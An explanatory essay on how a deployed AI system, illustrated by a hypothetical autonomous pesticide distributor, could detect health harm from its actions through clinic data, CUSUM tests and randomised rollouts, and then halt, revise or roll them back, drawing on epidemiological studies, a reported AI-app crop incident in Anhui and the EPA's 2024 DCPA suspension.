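# AI self-correction from observed outcomes: how deployed systems can detect harm and change or stop what they do

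## How a deployed system can correct itself from its results

An AI system that acts on the world can use evidence of what its actions did to change or stop them. The principle is old and simple. A thermostat switches off the heating when the room is warm enough, some insulin pumps suspend delivery when the wearer's blood sugar falls, and large software services return to an earlier version when errors rise after an update. The principle is harder to apply when the result that matters is people's health over weeks or years, because illness appears late and has many causes besides the system.

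A hypothetical AI system distributes pesticide. It forecasts where insects will damage crops, chooses a product and dose for each district, and dispatches the deliveries with little human input. People in some of those districts begin to fall ill. To respond by itself, the system needs a *harm signal*, a measurement from which it can infer harm, such as weekly counts of poisonings from local clinics. It then has to judge whether the pesticide caused the rise in poisonings, change or stop the deliveries, and keep checking whether the counts fall. The *correction loop* is this repeated sequence of acting, measuring results, judging the cause, changing or stopping the action, and checking the effect.

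A *halt* stops deliveries, in one district or everywhere, without replacing them. A *revision* continues deliveries in a changed form, such as half the dose or a different product. A *rollback* returns to an earlier setting that the operator believes is safe, such as last year's product and dose, or the forecasting model from before its latest update. A rollback restores only the settings and does not remove pesticide already on the fields.

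The right response depends a good deal on how severe the harm is and whether anyone can undo it. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) reserve suspension for safety-critical failures, such as a self-driving car that fails to detect a construction worker's hand gestures. If a car drives through puddles and splashes pedestrians, they think it can adapt while it stays in service. Pesticide poisoning is safety-critical, so it calls for suspension. They also separate observing an effect from recognising it as harmful. A robot may register the scratch it left on a wall without having any information that scratches are bad. The pesticide distributor could not even observe the effect, because its delivery data would not show that a farmworker was sick. Somebody has to connect it to the clinics, and that kind of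 connection is not yet routine. NIST, the US standards institute, held three workshops with practitioners in 2025 and concluded that monitoring AI systems after deployment is crucial and still fragmented.

A revision also has effects of its own. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, propose that engineers treat every change a system retains as a versioned repair and retest it before relying on it. Evidence about the old configuration may not hold for the new one.

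### Correction without new evidence

In research on language models, "self-correction" usually means that a model rereads its own answer and writes another, without new outside information such as observed results. This has had mixed results. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 open models this way, and on a reading-comprehension benchmark accuracy fell in 20 of 28 settings. One small model, Llama-3.1-8B, improved by 25.5 percentage points on arithmetic word problems but also turned 19.1% of its initially correct answers into wrong ones. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) found more consistent gains, especially on logic problems where a model can check a proposed answer against the stated conditions. On those problems, the second pass removed about two thirds of the errors on average.

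A system can't learn whether people are ill by rereading its delivery plan. It needs outside feedback, which the best current models use well when it is good. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models writing tasks with strict conditions, such as an exact word count. The models then received an exact report of every remaining fault and had up to eight attempts to fix them. Average success ranged from 17.4% for the weakest model to 99.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. So the strongest models almost always revise successfully, at least on short texts, when the report is complete and correct.

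A deployed system rarely gets such a report. In *Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Shen, Qu and colleagues (2026) describe the feedback in complex systems as often late, distorted or endogenous. Feedback is endogenous when the system's own decisions helped shape the data, an effect also called performativity. For the pesticide distributor, the most obvious problem is that feedback comes late.

### The delay between release and clearance

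*Feedback latency* is the time from an action to when its harm can be known and acted on. If the harm is an illness, people take time to fall ill, and clinics take time to report them. A statistical test then needs several reports to distinguish a rise from ordinary variation, after which a person or a rule has to decide what to do. The last stage is clearance, the removal of whatever the system had already released. Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues divide the delay in much the same way in *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks*, from exposure to the start of an intervention. They measure from exposure so that evaluators can compare data sources fairly. For example, sales of over-the-counter medicine may rise before any laboratory has a result, though they are much weaker evidence of a particular disease.

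Food poisoning illustrates how long it can take to detect harm. In the *Foodborne Outbreak Investigation Timeline* from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a person who eats contaminated food on day 1 feels ill on day 3 and sees a doctor on day 5. A laboratory identifies the germ on day 9. Shipping the sample to a public health laboratory can take up to another week, genetic sequencing runs to about day 21, and on day 23 CDC scientists can match the case to others and identify an outbreak. Symptoms take two of those days to appear. Most of the remaining time is spent on testing and transport, which more money and better organisation could shorten.

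The lag also makes the most recent counts too low. CDC's *When People Got Sick* (2026) charts 345 *Salmonella* cases that investigators linked to jalapeño peppers, though the true number is probably much higher because many people recover without a test. The chart carries a warning that it usually takes three to four weeks to determine whether a sick person belongs to the outbreak. If a system revised its action and read such a chart at face value two weeks later, it would find cases falling and count the revision a success, even though many recent cases had not yet been linked to the outbreak.

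Clearing a harmful product from sale can be slow even when nobody disputes the cause. ByHeart, a US maker of infant formula, recalled all its formula on 11 November 2025 during an outbreak of infant botulism. CBS News' *FDA warns 4 major retailers about failure to quickly stop sales* reports that the outbreak affected more than 50 babies in 19 states. Federal and state officials then made over 4,000 checks of shops. They found the formula still present at more than 175 locations in 36 states, in some cases more than three weeks after the retailers received notice, according to FoodNavigator-USA's *FDA targets recall breakdowns after ByHeart infant formula outbreak* (2025). The FDA, the US food and drug regulator, sent warning letters to the retailers and called the problem one of recall effectiveness. Sacks of pesticide in farmers' sheds would probably be no easier to retrieve.

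A simple estimate ties the delay to the damage:

people harmed ≈ excess harm rate × people exposed per week × weeks of delay

The excess harm rate is the share of exposed people who fall ill because of the pesticide. If the rate is 1 in 10,000 and deliveries expose 20,000 people a week, the pesticide causes two extra illnesses a week. If onset and reporting together take four weeks, detection six, a committee's decision two and clearance three, about 30 people fall ill over those 15 weeks. Exposure should taper off during clearance, so 30 is a little high, but a system still expanding into new districts would do more harm than the formula gives. If clinics record only a fraction of cases, the excess in the data also has to be scaled up.

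### Attribution

*Attribution* means establishing whether the system's action caused the observed harm, and which part of the action did so. A rise in poisonings after the deliveries began does not prove that the deliveries caused it. Some illness occurs every week with or without the deliveries, and CDC notes that such background cases make it hard to tell even which illness was the first in a *Salmonella* outbreak. Poisonings may also rise each spring if every grower sprays then, no matter who supplies the product.

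A *comparison group* of similar people or places that did not receive the pesticide gives an estimate of what would have happened without it. Suppose weekly poisonings rise from 2 to 4 in the districts the system serves, and from 2 to 3 in similar districts it does not serve. About one of the two extra weekly cases then probably has another cause, perhaps the weather or a change in how clinics record illness, so the before-and-after increase is about twice the harm the pesticide probably caused. But if wind carries the pesticide into the comparison districts, illness rises there too, and the comparison makes the pesticide look safer than it is.

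The distributor chooses where to deliver, so it partly controls how good the comparison will be. Serving the districts with the worst insect damage first makes commercial sense, but those districts may also have more farmworkers and so more poisonings of every kind. Choosing the delivery order at random would remove that difference on average. Randomly varying the dose would also help show whether the dose needs revising, but it would amount to an experiment on people who never agreed to take part.

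The system also needs a record of exposure because, as Pan, Hong and Xie stress, incident counts are not rates without one. Four poisonings among 40,000 people is the same rate as two among 20,000, so if a system doubles its coverage, its count should double even if the risk hasn't changed.

How much the system needs to know about the cause of harm depends on the response it is considering. A reasonable suspicion that the pesticide caused the harm may be enough for a temporary halt. To choose between a lower dose and a different product, the system needs to know whether the dose or the product caused the harm, and that usually takes more data.

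### False alarms, missed harm and the CUSUM test

Small counts vary by chance, so a system has to check whether harm has risen before anyone can ask what caused the rise. With an average of 2 poisonings a week, about one week in seven will have 4 or more. A system that halted after every such week would have about seven *false alarms* a year, signals of harm when the system has caused none, and farmers would lose part of a crop each time. Waiting for a week with 8 poisonings would avoid nearly all of these false alarms, but the system would miss a steady rise to 4.

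The better approach is to let the evidence accumulate. A *sequential test* is a statistical test that an operator can check as data arrive while controlling the rate of false alarms. One of the best known is the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in the 1950s. For the pesticide, it works as follows.

First, fix two rates to tell apart: the normal 2 poisonings a week and a harmful 4. Then, each week, work out how much better the count fits the harmful rate than the normal one. If poisonings occur independently, the number in a week follows the Poisson distribution, under which a count of x has probability e^(−rate) × rate^x / x!. Dividing the probability at rate 4 by the probability at rate 2 leaves e^(−2) × 2^x. The logarithm of that ratio is

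x ln 2 − 2

where ln 2 is about 0.693. A week with three or more cases gives a positive number and a week with two or fewer gives a negative one. Add the number to a running score, and whenever the score would drop below zero, set it to zero. Raise the alarm when the score reaches ln 100, which is about 4.61.

In this invented run, the true rate doubles at the start of week 4.

| Week | Poisonings | x ln 2 − 2 | Score |
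| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | −0.61 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | +0.08 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 1 | −1.31 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | +1.47 | 1.47 |
| 5 | 4 | +0.77 | 2.24 |
| 6 | 2 | −0.61 | 1.62 |
| 7 | 6 | +2.16 | 3.78 |
| 8 | 3 | +0.08 | 3.86 |
| 9 | 5 | +1.47 | 5.33, alarm |

The alarm goes off because the six weeks together fit the higher rate much better than the lower one, even though no single week is extraordinary. The floor at zero prevents a long period with little harm from building up a large negative score, which new harm would have to offset before the score could rise above zero.

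The test works because the score tends to fall while all is well and rise after the change (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021, *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*). The average weekly step is −0.61 at the normal rate and +0.77 at the harmful rate. The results in *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (Xie, Moustakides and Xie, 2022) imply that with a threshold of ln 100, or about 4.61, false alarms are on average at least 100 weeks apart. They also imply that the average delay before a true alarm is roughly the threshold divided by the average upward step, which is 4.61 / 0.77, or about six weeks. When both rates are known, no other test with the same spacing of false alarms has a shorter worst-case average delay.

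Raising the threshold to ln 1000 increases the guaranteed spacing of false alarms from about two years to about 19, but lengthens the average detection delay only from six weeks to nine. Smaller harms take longer to detect. A test designed for a rise from 2 to 3 needs about 21 weeks at the original threshold. Running many tests at once makes false alarms more frequent. If the system watches 100 districts separately, each with false alarms 100 weeks apart, it could face a false alarm somewhere every week.

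*Staged release* means starting with a small share of places and widening only if the results are good. It can reduce harm by less than the size of the first stage suggests, because a smaller release takes longer to test. Suppose the distributor begins with a tenth of its districts, where poisonings would go from 0.2 a week to 0.4. Harm accrues ten times more slowly, but the test needs about 60 weeks instead of six, so about 12 extra people fall ill during detection either way. The small start does reduce the extra illnesses during the nine weeks of onset, reporting, decision and clearance, from 18 to about 2. Total harm therefore falls by roughly half, from 30 people to 14. A tenfold reduction would need a more sensitive harm signal, such as blood tests of farmworkers.

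All this assumes a known and steady normal rate, which real clinics do not have. The 2022 paper handles an unknown harmful rate by estimating it from a moving window of recent data. Seasonal changes and reporting delays need separate corrections. An alarm also does not establish the cause. Buehler and colleagues treat a statistical deviation as a reason to investigate, but not as enough by itself to define an outbreak.

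### Wiener on slow people and fast machines

The case for letting a machine run this loop without waiting for people goes back to a worry of Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) disputes the assumption that people can interfere at any time with a machine they have made. In theory they can, but if the machine works much faster than they can understand what it is doing, their criticism may come long after it could have mattered, much as a car may hit a wall before the driver can react.

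He thought the difficulty came as much from information as from speed. "Human action is a feedback action," he wrote, so people need both a switch that stops the machine and enough information to know when to use it. He compared people without that information to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand because he has no sense of his body's position. He also gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum production, whose owner may go bankrupt with bottles he cannot sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

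In the article, Wiener wanted human understanding to keep pace with the machine's performance, and he wanted people to be quite sure of the purpose they put into any machine they could not interrupt. He did not propose automatic correction, though it looks like the natural answer. His demand about purpose also applies to a correction loop, because one built on clinic reports of poisoning will do nothing about a harm that never appears in those reports.

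How much time automation saves depends on which part of the delay is longest. In the pesticide case, replacing the two-week committee review with an instant rule cuts the delay from 15 weeks to 13 and prevents about 4 of the 30 illnesses. Faster reporting from clinics might well save more. In a software service where errors show up within minutes, the human decision can be most of the delay. Wiener also observed that trouble arises whenever two controllers on very different time scales act together, regardless of which is faster. The pesticide distributor can detect harm only as fast as people fall ill and clinics record it. If it replans its deliveries every hour, it will replace its plan nearly 700 times in the four weeks before the first illnesses reach its data.

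## Detecting health harm from a pesticide distribution system

Suppose the pesticide distributor serves 100 farming districts and can cancel any delivery it has scheduled. It logs each delivery's district, product, dose, quantity and date, and the version of the forecasting model that made the choice. Drones and farmers report when they spray, because exposure starts then, which may be months after delivery. The system also logs the reason for each choice. If it sends more pesticide to districts after a wet spring, an analyst needs to know that to compare them with other wet districts.

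The health data would have to come from elsewhere. Clinics and poison helplines could send weekly counts of poisonings. Birth records could supply each baby's weight, the length of the pregnancy and the mother's home district. Death records could supply infant deaths by cause. Photographs of the fields would show damage to crops. District totals would be enough for most purposes, and with them the system would not have to hold individuals' medical files.

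Automated sprayers already adjust their work using feedback from plants and spray. Camera-guided machines such as John Deere's See & Spray detect weeds and open a nozzle only above them. AgZen, an MIT spinout, adjusts its spraying with feedback on the spray itself, and MIT reports that in field tests the system could halve a farm's pesticide needs and improve yields. None of these machines appears to use health records. A sprayer covers one farm in a few hours, while an illness may turn up months later in a town downstream, so a distributor that serves whole districts is better placed to connect the illness to the spraying. How well it could do so depends mostly on how soon the harm appears.

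### A sesame crop that died overnight

On 10 July 2026 a 67-year-old farmer surnamed Wu, in Chuzhou, in China's Anhui province, asked an AI app how to control weeds and insects in his sesame. He had used the app for more than a year and trusted it. According to 凤凰网's *安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026), which reprints a report by Litchi News, the app recommended two insecticides and two herbicides, one of them fomesafen. Wu sprayed the mixture over the whole crop. By the next day the sesame was dying faster than the weeds. Fomesafen kills broad-leaved plants, including sesame. Local dealers said it was meant for soybean fields.

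OECD's *AI-Generated Pesticide Advice Destroys 150 Acres of Sesame in Anhui* gives the size of the field as 150 acres, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1654* (2026) gives about 25. Both figures probably come from the Chinese report, which gives 150 mu. That is 10 hectares, or just under 25 acres, so the larger figure looks like a unit error.

This harm was very easy to detect because it appeared within a day, in the place where Wu had sprayed, and the chemical has a known effect on plants of that kind. But Wu had already treated the whole crop by the time he could see the damage, so the feedback came too late to help him. IBTimes UK's *Farmer Follows AI App's Pesticide Advice* notes that he did not test a small area first and puts the loss at $22,200. If he had sprayed a single mu and waited a day, he would have lost about $150 worth of sesame. When harm appears this fast, staged release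 adds little delay and prevents nearly all of the damage.

The app identified fomesafen as the cause only after Wu went back and asked what had gone wrong. It could have found the risk before the crop died. OKDiario's *Un agricultor pierde 10 hectáreas de sésamo tras seguir una receta* (2026) points out that China's official database of pesticide labels lists fomesafen for soybean fields and warns about sensitive crops. Looking up the label would have been better than any amount of learning from results, and the distributor should check it before each delivery.

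### Poisonings within days

Acute poisoning usually causes symptoms within hours or days of exposure, so a system could in principle respond within weeks. But poisoning records are incomplete, because a case is counted only if the sick person goes to a clinic, the clinician connects the symptoms with a pesticide, and somebody files a report. Headache and nausea after a hot day in the fields can be mistaken for heat illness, and workers who fear losing their pay may not go to a clinic at all. The share of cases missed varies between countries and would rarely be available to the system.

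Incomplete records slow detection even if the share of missing cases never changes. In the earlier CUSUM example, poisonings rose from 2 to 4 a week and the test took about six weeks to raise the alarm. If clinics record only a quarter of cases, recorded poisonings rise from 0.5 to 1 a week, and the same test takes about 24 weeks. Around 48 extra people are then poisoned before the alarm, instead of 12. The distributor might therefore gain more from paying for a nurse to visit farms than from a better statistical test.

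### Frank's study of bats, insecticide and infant deaths

A pesticide might also do harm that no clinic would connect with it, such as slightly raising the risk that an infant dies. Nobody can see this in a single case, so a researcher has to compare populations, but farmers who spray heavily also differ from other farmers in many other ways.

Eyal Frank, an economist at the University of Chicago, used a wildlife disease to avoid this problem. White-nose syndrome, a fungal infection that kills hibernating bats, appeared in New York State in 2006 and spread from county to county over the following years. Bats eat crop insects, so farmers who lost their bats had a reason to spray more. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Frank compared counties the disease had reached with counties it probably had not, before and after its arrival. Kimbrough (2024), in *When bats die farmers use more pesticides infant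 deaths rise study shows*, counts 245 affected counties.

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It uses a comparison group, as the earlier example of poisonings in served and unserved districts did. Frank estimates 0.54 additional infant deaths per 1,000 births, which is a 7.9% rise in infant mortality, or 1,334 additional deaths. Insecticide use rose by 31.1% in the same counties, so each 1% increase in insecticide use was associated with about a 0.25% increase in infant mortality.

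According to EPIC's *Bat die off led to more insecticide use and more infant deaths*, he left out deaths from accidents and murders because insecticide was unlikely to cause them. Newsweek reports that he also controlled for drug-related deaths, economic conditions and changes in crops. Neither insecticide use nor infant mortality in one year predicted which counties the disease would reach the next year.

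The most detailed criticism comes from Marx-Stoelting, Tralau and colleagues (2025), in *Bats, bugs, and babies*. Most of them work on pesticide safety at Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment. They mainly object that Frank linked the bat disease to insecticide and to infant deaths but never tested the link between insecticide and infant deaths. Frank answered in a letter, which *Critical discussion of recently published claims of a causal relationship* (Marx-Stoelting, Tralau and colleagues, 2025) quotes and rebuts point by point. He wrote that farmers may have used many different insecticides with non-linear effects, so his analysis was poorly suited to estimating how harm varies with dose. His critics reply that if the relationship is too complex to model directly, the indirect evidence can't establish it either, and that he should have tested the blood of mothers and infants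 for insecticide.

I think the critics are right about the missing link.

Frank found that crop revenue fell by nearly 29% in the affected counties, and an income loss that large might harm infants even if insecticide did not. His controls for economic conditions reduce this worry, but county averages may not capture what happened to farm families.

The two sides also dispute the timing. In most single years, the margin of error for the estimated effect on infant mortality included zero, and the result became statistically significant only when Frank pooled the years in pairs. Insecticide use kept rising from the fourth year to the sixth, but the estimated effect on infant mortality fell between the fourth and the fifth. Frank called the pooling best practice, but his critics answer that the papers he cites for it warn about bias from pooling. The starting dates are also uncertain, because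 officials confirmed the disease a median of two years after they first suspected it. Frank moved every date back by two years, which is too much for some counties and too little for others.

Another objection is that a pattern across counties need not hold for individuals; assuming that it does is called the ecological fallacy. Marx-Stoelting and colleagues imagine a county where half the mothers grow poorer and lose access to good care while the other half grow richer. Infant deaths rise but average income stays the same, so controlling for average income misses the cause. This could happen, but to produce Frank's result, such income splits would have to follow the bat disease across many counties in different years, as he pointed out. The objection also matters less to a distributor than to a toxicologist, because the distributor acts on whole districts and needs to measure the effect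 at that level.

A less prominent figure in the commentary may be more troubling. When Frank used surveys of actual bat losses, the median county loss of 100,000 bats was associated with a rise of only 0.007 infant deaths per 1,000. His main estimate is 77 times larger. Frank urged caution because the surveys covered individual sites rather than whole counties, and a few counties with enormous losses could also distort the figure. Even so, the gap is large. Overall, the study provides fair evidence that infant mortality rose where the bats died, and weaker evidence that insecticide was the cause.

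### Reynier and Rubin's study of glyphosate and birth weight

In *Glyphosate exposure and GM seed rollout unequally reduced perinatal health*, Reynier and Rubin (2025) used a similar method to study the weedkiller glyphosate. In 1996 US farmers gained access to genetically modified (GM) crops that survive glyphosate, so they could spray it over a growing field and kill only the weeds. Glyphosate use rose by more than 750% over two decades, most steeply in counties whose soil and climate suited GM maize, soybeans and cotton. Soil and climate did not change in 1996, so a sudden divergence in perinatal health between suitable and unsuitable counties would point to something that arrived with the seeds.

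The two economists matched more than 9 million birth records from rural counties between 1990 and 2013 to glyphosate use in the mother's county. Before 1996, birth weight and length of pregnancy followed similar trends in both kinds of county, according to the University of Oregon. Afterwards, both measures worsened in the suitable counties relative to the others. At the average level of exposure, the results imply a pregnancy one day shorter and a baby 23 to 32 grams lighter, which is under 1% of a typical newborn's weight. The effect was 12 times as large among the tenth of births with the lowest expected weight as among the tenth with the highest.

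Rubin told OPB (2025) that any other cause would need to have affected those particular counties exactly when the GM crops arrived. He conceded that the study was not quite a randomised trial. The obvious candidate for another cause is the GM seed itself, which could have changed the other chemicals farmers used, how they worked the soil and how much they earned.

Ferraro, Brown and colleagues (2026) pursued that possibility in *Perhaps Still the Lesser Evil?*. They used sales data to measure GM seed adoption more accurately, and used the arrival of cheaper generic glyphosate as a separate source of variation. They found no consistent, significant effect across twelve measures of infant health, and their estimates were generally precise, so a lack of data probably doesn't explain the result. They also found signs that GM adoption coincided with other changes in farming that could affect health.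 These findings seriously challenge Reynier and Rubin's.

Studies that follow water, by contrast, have found evidence of harm. *Down the River* found worse birth outcomes in places that received water from areas where farmers used glyphosate on GM soybeans. In *Beyond the Fields*, Chen (2025) estimated that upstream glyphosate use in US Corn Belt counties led to about 88 additional newborn deaths a year in lower-income areas from 2001 to 2014, with a 90% interval from 32 to 143. She found no effect in higher-income areas. She also found no effect from downstream glyphosate use, which supports her result because a general change in farming should affect health in both directions along a river. Her results come from conference slides, and an effect in only one income group needs confirmation, though she found stronger effects where people relied on private water sources.

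Economists were still disagreeing in 2026 about a change in spraying that began in 1996, and regulators have not settled the matter either. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) determined in 2020 that glyphosate poses no risk to human health if people follow the label, but a federal appeals court voided that finding in 2022. National Law Review's *EPA Releases Glyphosate Human Health Open Literature Search Document for Public Comment* (2026) reports that the agency's 2017 assessment found no risks of concern, and its commentary considers a major change of position unlikely without strong new evidence. The EPA has scheduled an updated assessment for the end of 2026. According to National Law Review's *EPA and HHS Announce New Scientific Partnership to Strengthen Glyphosate Review* (2026), it will cover reproductive and developmental evidence. The European Union renewed its approval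 of glyphosate for ten years in 2023, but according to Chen, its limit for drinking water is about 7,000 times stricter than the American one.

A distributor would have one advantage over all these researchers, because its own log would record how much of which product went where, and when. Rubin complained that nobody in the United States tracks glyphosate when farmers apply it, and he and Reynier had to work with county estimates.

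### How many births it takes

Even a perfect log leaves the problem of chance. Take an infant mortality rate of 5.5 per 1,000 births and ask how many births a system needs to detect a rise of 7.9%, to about 5.93 per 1,000. Let the test have a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power. For two groups of equal size, one exposed and one not, the number of births in each group is

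n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is 0.0055 and p₁ is 0.0059345. The value 1.645 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate in a one-sided test, which looks only for a rise, and 0.842 comes from the 80% power. The result is about 372,000 births in each group.

Among 372,000 births, the expected number of infant deaths is about 2,046 without the pesticide and 2,208 with it. Chance alone would typically shift this difference of 162 deaths by about 65 in either direction. With a tenth as many births, the expected difference would be 16 deaths, which is smaller than the typical shift from chance of about 21.

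Detecting a smaller effect requires far more data. If the distributor raised pesticide use by 10% instead of 31.1%, Frank's ratio would imply a 2.5% rise in infant mortality, and the test would need about 3.6 million births in each group.

The formula also assumes that births are independent and carry the same risk. Births in one district share hospitals, employers, weather and water, so their risks rise and fall together. Because of this clustering, another thousand births in the same district add less information than a thousand in a new one. Suppose that, pesticide aside, the true infant mortality rates of districts differ with a standard deviation of 10% of the average. With 100 districts in each group, the requirement rises from 372,000 births to about 474,000. With 50 it is about 652,000, and with 25 about 2.6 million. With 21 or fewer, no number of births is enough, because adding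 births doesn't average out the differences between districts.

The table converts this into years, for regions with 12 births a year per 1,000 people and half the births in each group.

| Population of region | Births a year in each group | Years if births were independent | Years with 50 districts in each group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 6,000 | 62 | 109 |
| 10 million | 60,000 | 6.2 | 10.9 |
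| 100 million | 600,000 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

The first babies exposed throughout pregnancy are born about nine months after pesticide deliveries begin, and infant mortality counts deaths up to the first birthday, so the full wait is up to 21 months longer. Comparing each district with its own past would remove stable differences between districts and shorten the wait, but it would not remove differences in how their mortality rates change.

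These figures also matter to the dispute over Frank's pooling of years. His 1,334 deaths at 0.54 per 1,000 imply about 2.5 million births in affected counties. Spread over as much as a decade, that is a few hundred thousand a year, around the minimum needed even before allowing for clustering. Single years would often fail to reach significance even if the effect were real, so their failure is weak evidence against his finding. But clustering was probably strong, because a county whose neighbour had the disease one year had an 84% chance of having it the next. The 245 counties therefore give much less information than the same number of independent ones.

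Birth weight is a far more sensitive harm signal than death, since every baby has a weight and few die. If individual weights vary with a standard deviation of about 550 grams, the same kind of test needs about 7,100 births in each group to detect a loss of 23 grams, before adjusting for clustering. A region of 10 million people would have enough births for both groups in about six weeks. However, many things can shift average weight by 23 grams, and more births don't help to tell them apart.

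### What else changes when deliveries begin

The effects of weather are probably the hardest to separate from those of the pesticide, because weather affects both deliveries and people's health. A warm, wet spring brings more insects, so the system sends more pesticide. Heat may also bring on early births, and rain washes all kinds of farm chemicals into wells. A system that compared months of heavy and light delivery would attribute some of the weather's health effects to the pesticide.

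Other chemicals that farmers use raise a similar problem. A farmer who receives a new insecticide may stop using an old one, and the health data then reflect the effect of the switch. If the old product was more harmful, the new one can look harmless or even beneficial while still doing some harm. The log covers only what the distributor delivers, so the system also needs reports of what else farmers spray.

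People also move between districts. Seasonal workers may breathe the pesticide in one district and fall ill or give birth in another, which makes the first district look safer than it is and the second more dangerous. If families who can afford to leave a heavily sprayed district do so, those who stay will be poorer on average and have lighter babies, even if the pesticide does no harm.

The deliveries may also change how many cases are recorded. Suppose the distributor trains clinic staff to recognise poisoning, and they begin to record half of all cases instead of a quarter. The count doubles although the number of poisonings has not changed, and a CUSUM test raises an alarm just as it would if poisonings had doubled. The distributor should therefore train staff in every district well before the first delivery.

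Some checks can expose these mistakes. Chen tested whether glyphosate appeared to affect deaths from external causes, which it should not, and found no effect. The distributor could run the same check on road deaths. If they seem to rise with deliveries, the comparison is flawed.

### Random starting dates

Unlike Frank or Reynier and Rubin, the distributor can decide by lottery when each district starts. Suppose it draws ten groups of ten districts and starts one group every four months, so that all 100 have started after three years. At any time until then, the system can compare districts that have started with districts still waiting. Because the order is random, a hot summer, a new hospital or a cause nobody has thought of is as likely to affect a district that has started as one that is waiting.

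The lottery also provides a test that accounts for clustering. The system calculates the difference in birth weight between exposed and waiting districts, then recalculates it for thousands of other orders the lottery could have produced. If fewer than 5% of those orders give a difference at least as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

Pesticide can spread between districts even when their start dates are random. Chen found effects from glyphosate use up to 200 kilometres upstream, so a district still waiting for the pesticide may drink water contaminated by spraying upstream. The distributor could randomize whole river basins instead, but then it would have perhaps 15 units rather than 100, and the calculation above shows how badly so few units limit the test.

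Three years is also too short to detect the rarest harms. In a region of 10 million people, 360,000 births would occur during the rollout, about half of them in districts that had started. The smallest rise in infant mortality that this many births could reveal is about 11 or 12%, before adjusting for clustering, so there would be too few to detect the 7.9% rise in Frank's study. After the last group starts, no comparison group remains. The distributor could make some districts wait longer, but if the pesticide turns out to be safe, their farmers will have gone without its benefits for that extra time.

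### Whether such an experiment is ethical

The case for a lottery is strongest when regulators have approved the product, every district will receive it anyway, and supplies are too short to serve them all at once. A random order is arguably fairer than serving the best customers first, and it exposes only people who would have been exposed anyway. Without a lottery, people bear the same risk and learn much less from it. This is roughly what happened with glyphosate.

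Consent is the main difficulty, because a pregnant woman can refuse to join a drug trial but can't opt out of the air and water in her district. Farmers get most of the benefit, while farmworkers and infants bear much of the risk. Districts could agree through their councils or at public meetings, though a council dominated by farmers may not represent farmworkers. An ethics committee independent of the distributor should approve the plan, and residents should know when spraying starts and where to report illness.

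The choice of harm signal is also an ethical matter. A test based on infant deaths needs 372,000 exposed births, and 162 additional infants in the exposed group would be expected to die before it is complete. If the pesticide also lowered birth weight by 23 grams, a test of birth weight could detect that after about 7,100 exposed births, by which point about three additional infants would be expected to die. Waiting for the deaths would be hard to justify when a faster signal is available, even one that leaves more doubt about the cause.

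Reasonable suspicion of serious harm also undermines the case for starting at all. A lottery over dates is defensible while informed people are unsure whether the product does harm at the approved dose. That uncertainty would not justify raising the dose in some districts to see what happens, and the distributor should not be able to begin such an experiment by itself, even if it calculates that the data would be valuable.

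## Reducing, replacing or stopping a pesticide after an alarm

An alarm gives the distributor a reason to act before it knows what is making people ill. The distributor can stop every delivery at once or take a milder step, and each option requires different knowledge.

| Response | What the distributor needs to know | Who still faces a risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warn residents and farmworkers | Who is likely to come into contact with the pesticide, and when | Anyone who can't stay away |
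| Widen the unsprayed buffer zone around fields | Whether drift reaches people outside the fields, and how far it travels | Workers inside the fields |
| Lower the dose | Whether harm falls with the dose, and whether less still controls the insects | Everyone, probably to a lesser degree |
| Change the product | Whether the product is at fault, and whether the substitute is safer for people | Everyone, from the substitute |
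| Pause some districts | Whether serious harm is plausible | People in the other districts |
| Stop everywhere | Whether the likely harm outweighs the losses from stopping | People near residues and leftover stock |
| Recall stock | Who holds it, and how much | People near residues |

Lowering the dose requires more evidence than temporarily halting use of the pesticide. If one careless spraying crew is causing the illness, for example, halving the dose everywhere may let much of the harm continue.

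Some decisions to stop spraying don't require health data or a theory of how the pesticide affects people. A US rule requires workers to suspend spraying whenever anyone is within 25 or 100 feet, depending on the method, according to EPA's *FAQs on the 2024 Application Exclusion Zone (AEZ) Rulemaking* (2024). A spraying machine with a camera could follow the same rule.

### The EPA's order against DCPA

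In August 2024 the EPA stopped all sale and use of DCPA, a weedkiller that American growers used mainly on broccoli, cabbage and onions. This was the agency's first emergency action of this kind in almost 40 years, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions about the Current Status of Dimethyl Tetrachloroterephthalate*.

The evidence came mainly from rats. EPA's *Pesticides; Emergency Order Suspending the Registrations of All Pesticide Products* (2024) describes a study in which DCPA disturbed the thyroid hormones of fetuses at a tenth of a dose that did not harm their mothers' thyroids. In humans, this could impair a child's brain development. The agency thought nobody was likely to trace the damage to a pesticide when it was discovered years later, so clinic reports would probably never have set off an alarm.

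Before deciding to stop all use of the pesticide, the EPA examined narrower measures that the manufacturer, AMVAC, had proposed. For each, it calculated a margin of exposure, which is the highest dose that did not affect the rat fetuses divided by the dose a person would probably receive. For workers, it wanted a margin of at least 100 to allow for differences between rats and humans and among humans.

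A 200-foot buffer zone removed the agency's concern about bystanders, and a ban on spraying over transplanted crops removed its concern about workers who enter the fields afterwards. The people who mix and spray the product were harder to protect. Spraying in narrow bands halved the treated area but gave them a margin of only 32 to 41. Limiting how much each worker could handle in a day raised the margin to 98.

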